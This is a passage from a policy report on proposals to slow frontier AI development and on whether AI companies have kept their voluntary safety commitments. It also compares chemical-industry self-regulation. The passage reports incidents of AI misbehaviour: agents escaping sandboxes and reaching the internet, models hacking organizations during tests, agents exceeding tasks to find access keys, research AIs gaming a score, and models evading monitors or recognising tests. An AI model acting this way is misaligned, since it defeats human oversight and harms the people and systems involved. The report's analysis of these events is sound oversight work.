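The numbers are invented, but the pattern would hold for other numbers. The waiting period sets a minimum time for each turn of the loop, however fast the research becomes. It does not limit how much better each model is, so it would not prevent a single large jump. A company could also keep using its older models during the wait, and might start training another model with their help.

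Anthropic's own 14-day rule is much weaker than what Amodei wants Congress to require. He says that even a short delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen it (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*). Two weeks is enough for automated tests but short for slow experiments with human experts. The difference is understandable for a company acting alone. Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei calling even six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A law that applied to all of them would not change which ones are ahead.

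A company could try to avoid triggering the waiting period. According to Diario TI, Amodei's legal version covers models "much more capable" than earlier ones. A developer could train a series of models that are each only slightly better, and none would trigger the wait. To prevent this, the law would need to compare each new model with the last one that completed a wait, not with the one immediately before it.

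Enforcement is harder still, because the rule governs what happens inside a company. A regulator can see that a model has gone on sale, but not which model wrote a piece of research code. To find that out, someone would have to read the company's internal logs and talk to its staff. The fourth principle therefore depends on the third, because without embedded evaluators or inspectors with similar access, regulators would have to take the company's word that it had observed the waiting period.

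Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that in September Amodei had raised a speed limit only as a possible subject for global talks. By November he wanted Congress to legislate one. But waiting periods alone would not soon produce the extra year or two he hopes for. Even if every day of waiting delayed progress by a full day, gaining one year would take four 90-day waits or six 60-day waits. The rest of the delay would have to come from the fifth principle.

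### OpenAI's shared thresholds

The fifth principle needs a measure of capability that works for every company. Pachocki proposed one on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from learning to predict text during pretraining, and that the industry should therefore track how well models predict text.

Perplexity measures this. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The test gives a model a text that it did not see in training and records the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens:

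log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p* over all tokens

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity, and lower values are better. If a model always gave the correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity would be 0.69 and its perplexity would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI scores its models on a fixed sample of its internal code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI's models developed powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once their scores fell below 0.8. After an upgrade, a model scoring about 0.76 began to answer long-standing mathematical questions one after another. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these scores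 correspond to perplexities of 2.7, 2.5, 2.2 and 2.1, so small improvements have accompanied large changes in what models can do.

Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and a concrete milestone they must reach before crossing it. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Further limits and milestones would follow. He has not proposed a number or a date for the first limit (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast, not the proposed ceiling (Exame, 2026, *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura*).

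Perplexity has an advantage over computing power as the basis for a limit because it reflects improvements from more efficient algorithms, which let a developer build a better model with the same computing power. Developers can also often predict a large model's perplexity from smaller training runs, so a limit could apply before the expensive run began.

But perplexity misses much of the recent progress. In a list reproduced by Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki acknowledges that it does not count step-by-step reasoning, which has drastically increased what models can do. Zvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that in OpenAI's own figures GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. A limit based only on perplexity would have registered little change while chatbots became agents.

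Microsoft's AI chief objected that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Companies split text into tokens differently and train on different material, so a model trained on more code will do better on OpenAI's test. A regulator could reduce the problem by testing every model on the same secret texts and scoring it per character instead of per token, but a company could still improve its score by training on similar material. Pachocki himself wants limits based on several measurements. Perplexity would be most useful as an early warning to help regulators choose which models to examine more closely.

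On 30 November Altman and Brockman built on his idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their first principle is that society should limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, although the limit could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Their second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. The first threshold would concern whether people can still monitor what a model does.

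They go further than Amodei in arguing that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding, so better alignment alone would not justify removing the limit. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and they called on other leading developers to commit to the same, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Altman admitted that this was "not a natural position" for him, in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

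OpenAI's plan does not yet make a case for legislation. Diario TI pointed out that it relies on an agreement between laboratories, gives governments no specific role, and does not explain who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei's plan would have legal force, but it needs a form of measurement. OpenAI's perplexity metric is a candidate, and Amodei has welcomed it as a step towards a common measure.

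### The case for a binding halt

Advocates of a halt think pacing is too weak. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, makes the starkest case. Its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece. Training rewards behaviour, so a system can learn to behave well without acquiring the goals its makers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence with the wrong goals to kill everyone, because humans would compete with it for resources and might try to stop it.

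Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers have to get superintelligence right on the first attempt, with methods they could test only on weaker systems, because a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. They also argue that nobody knows what level of capability is dangerous. If so, a company can't safely advance to just below that level, and slowing down only means reaching it later. Amodei's extra year or two would help only if researchers were close to a solution, and MIRI doesn't think they are.

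A halt can also make sense to someone who is more optimistic about alignment. In *AI #197*, Zvi argues that even an aligned superintelligence would create very strong pressure to hand it control of the future, and that every known alternative then looks worse in some way. He considers it "kind of insane" to keep trying to build one without a good plan for that situation. Altman and Brockman accept much of this argument, but they think movable limits can keep people in control while development continues.

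The proposals for a halt vary widely in what they would stop:

- The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work led to modern AI.
- MIRI researchers drafted an international agreement in November 2025, to be led by the United States and China. It would cap the computing power used in training, put large groups of AI chips under monitoring, and restrict research that could get around the cap. People could keep using existing AI applications.
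- The Casar-Sanders bill would apply only in the United States.
- Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have also proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres. Their concerns include jobs, electricity prices and the environment as well as AI safety.

| Proposal | What it would prohibit | What would end the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support |
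| MIRI's draft agreement | Training runs above 10^24 operations, and unmonitored groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s | Confidence that development can continue without the risk of extinction, with no set date |
| Casar-Sanders bill | AI above a certain level of capability | Nothing, because the ban is permanent |
| Data-centre moratorium | Building new AI data centres | National safeguards passed by Congress |

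MIRI's cap on training compute is the most concrete and the strictest. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, 20 times the limit, so the agreement would prohibit repeating that 2022 run. MIRI chose such a low number because algorithms keep improving, and a cap that is safe today might allow a dangerous model in ten years.

The Statement on Superintelligence is less specific. It sets no threshold for superintelligence, so companies could disagree about whether a given model is on the way to it. It also doesn't specify who would determine that scientists had reached a consensus. This vagueness helped people with very different politics to sign it, but a law would have to resolve both questions.

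The data-centre moratorium would be easier to enforce than either, because a large construction site is hard to hide. But it targets AI development only indirectly. Companies could keep training models in their existing data centres, and a METR employee quoted by Zvi believes much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. The bill would probably slow the industry's growth without preventing the kind of model MIRI fears.

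Competition with China is a weaker objection to MIRI's plan than to a halt in the United States alone, since China would be a party to the agreement, but that agreement would be hard to reach. Scientific American pointed out that even a slowdown would need rival companies and several governments to accept the same limits at the same time, and no treaty obliges them to. A treaty would bind them, but governments would first have to fear superintelligence more than they fear each other.

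A long halt would also sacrifice far more of AI's benefits than a short delay. The earlier estimate for a six-month delay assumed that AI would eventually provide benefits worth 9 million lives a year, so a 20-year halt would lose the equivalent of 180 million lives. It would break even if it reduced the chance of human extinction by 2.25 percentage points. MIRI considers extinction the likely result of continuing, so on its view the halt is clearly worthwhile. Someone who puts the total risk at 1% should reject a 20-year halt on these numbers, unless they also count future generations.

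A 20-year halt would also pass this test for many people who put the risk at 5% or 10%, but only if it removed much of the danger and didn't just postpone it. Amodei and MIRI therefore disagree partly about what researchers could achieve in the time gained, and how much of that time they need.

### Whether safety work lags behind capability

Advocates of pacing and of a halt both assume that developers are learning to build powerful AI faster than they are learning to make it safe. If safety work were keeping up, the case for slowing down would be much weaker.

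Some of the best evidence for a lag comes from OpenAI. Its leaders say that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, and OpenAI reported this about Astra's reasoning in particular. Monitors that read a model's reasoning work only if that reasoning is legible and honest. A model might shorten its reasoning, leave out important steps, or write what it expects a monitor to approve of.

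According to the Free Press Journal, Pachocki predicts that current methods of auditing alignment will degrade further and that models will become better at recognising when they are being tested. A model that recognises a test can behave well during it and differently afterwards, which would make good test results less meaningful. OpenAI has a commercial reason to say that its models are safe, so these admissions deserve more weight than similar claims from its critics.

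Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Amodei's September essay, said that AI companies were building machines much smarter than humans while "underinvesting in safety", Singh reported. His opinion is informed, but it does not show how much investment would be enough.

Some safety measures improved as models became more capable. Astra did better than Sol on OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face attack, which counts against the claim that capability always outruns safety. But OpenAI already knew what to correct, so the result shows that developers can fix a known problem quickly. The argument for slowing down is mostly about problems they haven't found yet.

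AI can also speed up safety research. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 worked on how a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, a standard problem in alignment. Researchers score a method by how much of the strong model's full ability it brings out, where 0% means the strong model does no better than its supervisor. Two human researchers reached 23% after a week on existing methods, and the copies of Claude reached 97% after about five more days.

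If AI could do this across all of alignment research, safety might accelerate along with capability, and a slowdown would delay both. But the method brought no clear improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models. Some of the AIs doing the research also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. The task suited automation because a computer could grade every attempt, but nobody has an automatic test for whether a model's goals are good. Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to match how much it could speed up pretraining.

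Extra time seems to produce some safety work. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring during its six-week training delay, and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count is weak evidence of how serious the issues were, and ordinary software flaws are easier to find than a model's hidden goals. Still, this work partly counters the objection that researchers would have nothing useful to do during a delay.

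The evidence that monitoring lags behind capability is stronger than the evidence that safety as a whole does. Anyone can plot capability scores over time, but safety has no common scale, so nobody can say how far behind it is. Pachocki's milestones would help even without a law. If developers named the monitoring tools they needed before the next threshold, outsiders could see whether they had those tools before they reached it.

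### What the public wants

Polls suggest that Americans would support stronger rules, but they are less informative about whether Americans would support a slowdown. The 71% who told Quinnipiac University they preferred stricter guardrails could have meant audits, age limits or a complete ban.

An older survey came closer to the question. The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, and 64% said developers should either never build superhuman AI or wait until it was proved safe and controllable. Another 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban, and the survey predates the Hugging Face attack and Amodei's essays.

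The 64% also includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would accept superhuman AI after sufficient proof, so it covers supporters of both positions described here. Respondents did not have to say how much proof they would need, or whether they would still want to wait if that delayed new medicines or if China carried on. Congress would learn more from a poll that asked about a specific proposal, such as a 90-day waiting period, and stated those drawbacks.

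## Whether AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

The case for a law is weaker if companies keep their promises without one. The Accord was nine weeks old on 4 December, too new to judge, but five of its six signatories had made similar promises to the White House in 2023. Many leading developers made further promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

A company can keep a promise, break it, or change it before having to act on it. Changing it isn't dishonest if the company reserved the right to do so, and the new version is sometimes better. But a promise to stop protects people only if it still applies when the company would rather continue.

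### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight commitments with President Biden's White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to:

- have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers, which is called red-teaming
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
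- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy
- reward people who report flaws
- help users recognise AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on their models' abilities, limits and safety tests
- do research on risks to society
- use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change

The promises were to last until regulations covered the same issues. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI but left these commitments in place.

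*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 specific actions. A company earned a point for each action that its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had taken. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and action. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their co-authors.

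| Signed | Share of the 30 points | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Adobe 50%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

(The paper prints 36.7% for Adobe, but its averages only work out if Adobe scored 50%.)

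The average company scored 53%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps it market them. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

These scores are not the share of promises companies kept. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company might have good reasons not to describe its security in public. Several companies also got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images because they made no models that produced either.

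Public reporting is the exception, because the companies had promised to publish, so a company that published nothing broke its promise. Even OpenAI, the top scorer, did not earn the points for reporting its flagship model's limitations and appropriate uses. This is the study's clearest evidence of broken promises, although the researchers may have overlooked a document. Wang and colleagues blame much of the uncertainty on the White House, which created no way to monitor whether companies kept their promises.

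The Accord shares that weakness, so a similar study in 2028 would probably also have to rely on what companies chose to disclose.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, and a few others joined later. They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds in their framework.

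Most of the leading American developers published a framework, although xAI had only a draft in February 2025 and did not finish it until August. Two signatories, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), broke their promise. They still had no framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

It is much harder to tell whether companies have followed the frameworks they did publish. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, assessed 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria for identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural in a field so much younger than aviation or nuclear power. They also found many commitments too vague for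 an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

Reviewers face the same problem. If they grade a framework's promises as written, the result depends heavily on how they interpret those promises, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). One remedy is to turn each promise into specific controls before the review starts. For example, "We will limit access to model weights" could become a list of who has access and a log of when they used it.

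The Seoul promise not to develop a dangerous model has no exception for companies whose rivals are less careful, but a company can avoid breaking it by raising its own thresholds.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available up to 3 June. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators within an area. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades. An A counts as 4.0, a C as 2.0 and an F as 0.

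| Company | Overall grade and score | Previous grade, winter 2025 | Grade for safety framework | Has it published a framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | Yes |
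| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | No |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI's score, for example, is 0.02 points short of a C+. Meta's improvement is larger. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta was among the worst on existential safety in an earlier edition.

The index measures how careful a company is, and keeping promises is only part of that, so a company that promised little and kept its promises could still fail. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their model weights and let customers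 add their own safeguards.

The index and the SaferAI study agree that safety frameworks are too vague, but their findings are not fully independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to assess the frameworks.

The reviewers' most important finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. This finding does not depend on the grades, and anyone can check it by comparing old and new versions of the policies. Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies also reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models.

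### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's pledge was the best known. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. A model at level 2 might give some information about biological weapons, but not reliably or in more detail than a web search would. A model at level 3 could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge make or use such a weapon, so the policy required Anthropic to protect it better against theft and misuse.

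Under the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic's system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models become dangerous faster than its safeguards improve. This requirement did not depend on what other companies were doing.

Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced it with promises to delay that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's main reason was that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace.

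*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* summarizes Anthropic's review of its old policy, which found that the policy had led the company to build stronger safeguards and had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. But the policy had not produced agreement on how dangerous particular models were, and governments had been slow to act. A company's pledge to pause on its own makes more sense if others will soon have to pause too, and by 2026 Anthropic no longer expected this.

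Critics replied that the pledge was valuable because it did not depend on circumstances. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and now relies on arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute urged Anthropic to reverse it. Similar complaints date back at least to May 2025, when *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum as Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4.

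An insider defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the same forum. The post argues that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. It concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was making commitments it could not later abandon.

On the forum LessWrong, readers of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disputed whether the pledge had ever applied regardless of what competitors did. One reader quoted an earlier explanation of such policies, which said companies would delay development if necessary to get safeguards ready. The reader thought it would be odd if this had silently meant "unless our competitors carry on". But the same explanation also warned that voluntary commitments might be too hard to enforce on everyone.

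The defence is right that Anthropic did not break the pledge. The old text allowed changes, and no public evidence shows that the conditions for a pause had been met before the company changed its policy. But the pledge was weaker than it looked, because it covered only what Anthropic would do under its current policy, which the company could replace just when a pause became expensive.

The timing does not show whether cost was the reason. By then, Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold. A company trying to escape an approaching duty would have acted at that point, but so would a company that had honestly concluded that stopping alone would make the world less safe.

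### Promises that companies kept

Anthropic has also kept promises to its own disadvantage. In February 2025, shortly before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety staff warned that the model might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were about to release their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He postponed the release anyway, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg. After almost a week of tests, staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

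Three months later, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the level 3 safeguards it had promised in 2023, after tests suggested that the model might help novices make biological weapons. But Anthropic had made a late change to the security standard, so it kept only part of its original promise.

In September 2026 Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators. He wrote that they had started work by the end of November. He also claims that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. He may be right, but outsiders can count only the cases they know about.

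OpenAI likewise followed much of its framework when it classified Astra as Critical. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited OpenAI for its extensive outside testing but noted that some of it finished only after staff were already using the model widely inside the company.

These examples suggest that companies often keep promises to test, report and add safeguards. Promises to stop are harder to keep because a company that stops gives up more and helps its competitors.

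### Pauses and delays in 2026

The table lists the main pauses, delays and withheld releases that companies announced in 2026. It leaves out restrictions that the government ordered or requested, such as the June ban on two Anthropic models.

| Company and date | What stopped | For how long | What continued | What prompted it | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Public release of Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, in June | Selected companies used the model to strengthen their defences | The model's ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws | Companies with early access could test its abilities |
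| Meta, before mid-September | Release of its Muse agent | Several months | Safety and security work on the agent | Meta's own concerns | Only Meta |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks, but the largest run waited until 28 August | Some training and testing of Astra under stricter controls | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Only OpenAI |
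| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Higher-risk training environments and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks | Lower-risk training | It followed the discovery that Claude had hacked three organizations during tests | Only Anthropic |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Tests in which agents tried to escape | A research model gained limited internet access | METR and Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's systems but had not verified its fixes |
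| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Past its planned October date | Internal use of frontier models, from 1 October | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Outsiders can see whether a model is on sale, but not all of its test results |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Work on existing models | A decision to require better security and alignment first | Its share prospectus also mentioned a delay |

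OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after its September pause but did not announce this until 23 October, three weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The public had also learned of the pause late. Boston 25 News (2026) reported that OpenAI announced it on Friday, 25 September, five days after it began.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and cut off internet access before it resumed training. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That leaves open whether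 they could do so with more effort.

The AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research announced on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

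Even the reason for the September pause is not entirely clear. OpenAI linked it to the research model's internet access. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* described it alongside a wider series of incidents, including one in which agents gathering data from US government websites went beyond their tasks and found developers' access keys on the Education Department's site. Both could have contributed, and if the wider reports did, publicity may have influenced the decision as well as the security failure.

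OpenAI promised in writing to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The August pause came close to testing that promise. Some work on Astra continued during the weeks when OpenAI could not rule out that the model was Critical.

If "cannot rule out" was enough to trigger the promise, OpenAI arguably broke it by letting some development continue. If only a firm classification counts, the company kept the promise and never had to halt because of it, since it announced the classification and adequate safeguards together. The framework let OpenAI decide when the evidence was firm enough, so the company could largely control when its duty began.

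### Stops made before and after an incident

Three of the stops in the table, OpenAI's in August and September and Anthropic's in August, came after the company's models had broken into other systems or escaped their restrictions. The other four came before the model involved was known to have caused such an incident, although GPT-6.1 Astra's delay came only eight days after another OpenAI model had escaped.

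The stops after incidents all affected training, while most of those made in advance affected only release. Anthropic's pretraining delay is the only case in the table in which a company held back the training of a frontier model without a security failure to explain it. ABC News reported that Amodei has promised to extend the delay if safety work is not far enough along by January.

Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay is the best evidence in 2026 that a company will slow down voluntarily, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much it slowed Anthropic's work. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), which posted the announcement on LessWrong, asked whether it might be "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to use its computers for their later training. If so, a six-week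 gap before the next pretraining run would barely slow its work. To check, an outsider would need the schedule Anthropic had before it decided on the delay.

Other commenters thought a fake delay would be foolish because Anthropic would risk its reputation for a small gain and an employee would probably expose the deception. Such exposure is more plausible at Anthropic than at most of its competitors. The Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and its reviewers thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not lived up to their policies.

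The share prospectus is further evidence that the delay was real, because investors can sue a company for misleading them in a prospectus. It is dated 26 October, a week before the midterm elections, so the Democrats' victory cannot explain the original decision. But the decision came after the Hugging Face attack, the employees' letter and months of public criticism, so the prospectus cannot show what Anthropic would have done without those pressures.

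Anthropic can report what it did and why it thinks it did it, but it cannot show that it would have done the same without pressure, because nobody can observe that case. Executives also have an interest in presenting a stop as voluntary, since this makes the company look responsible and a law look less necessary. Even an honest executive may not know how much criticism influenced a decision that several people made together.

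Public pressure affects what companies disclose. Google's Gemini hacked into three companies during a test in May, but Google did not report it until 18 September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and reported its own three break-ins nine days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. If companies sometimes wait for a reporter's inquiry or a rival's disclosure before they disclose an incident, their announcements are an incomplete record of when they should have stopped.

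Decisions made out of public view are better evidence of whether companies keep their commitments. The closest example is Anthropic's delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when commercial pressure favoured release. Bloomberg's account of the delay appeared only months later. The delay lasted only about a week, and Anthropic's policy at the time still contained the pledge to pause.

The record therefore gives the government some reason to rely on companies for tests, reports and short delays, but much less reason to expect a long halt while competitors continue. The leading companies have weakened the promises that would have required a long halt, and the longest halt to frontier training in the table is Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, which had not ended by 4 December.

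## How self-regulation has worked in other industries

AI companies have made voluntary commitments for only a few years, but other industries have regulated themselves for decades. Chemical manufacturers adopted a safety code that carried no penalties for violations. Nuclear operators set up an inspection body whose findings can raise a careless operator's costs. Biologists paused some of their own experiments for several months. Boeing's 737 MAX was only partly self-regulated, because the law required the government to approve the aircraft but let Boeing's employees do some of the checking.

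### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the whole industry, and the share of people with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

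Members promised to follow ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox (2000) explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the codes prescribed procedures but not results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but could do so by redesigning a production line or using less paper in its offices.

Companies assessed their own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check their assessments. Only the association could punish a breach, by expelling the member, and it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits the penalties that competitors can impose on each other.

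King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. The federal government had collected reports of toxic releases from individual factories since 1987, so the researchers could compare members with non-members before and after the programme began. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies up to 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

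King and Lenox weighted each chemical released by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's releases with their estimate of what a plant of its size and type would normally release that year.

Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme started, and they cleaned up more slowly afterwards. Releases across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members sped up. King and Lenox suspect opportunism, in which a company with a poor record can join to share the group's good name and then do little because nobody checks.

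The evidence that Responsible Care did not help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

The programme seems to have done better at preventing accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second statistical method also showed a reduction, but less than a quarter as large.

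One possible explanation is that accidents damage a company's own equipment, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. Voluntary codes may work best when they help companies do what is already in their financial interest.

The industry later tightened Responsible Care. A defender of the programme told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. From 2005, every member needed third-party certification. King wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that his research with Lenox had helped the programme achieve its promise.

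Later studies do not support that optimism. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no statistically significant effect on accidents either. A likely reason is that certifiers examine a company's management system, which can be in good order at a plant that still pollutes heavily. An AI auditor who only confirms that a company's controls work "as intended", as the Accord asks, could have just as little effect.

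Responsible Care may have protected the industry's reputation anyway. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that accidents at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major crisis, and that this harm decreased once the industry had the programme. But companies had created the programme because they suffered for each other's accidents, so if it reassured people without making plants cleaner, it also weakened their reason to police each other.

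### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

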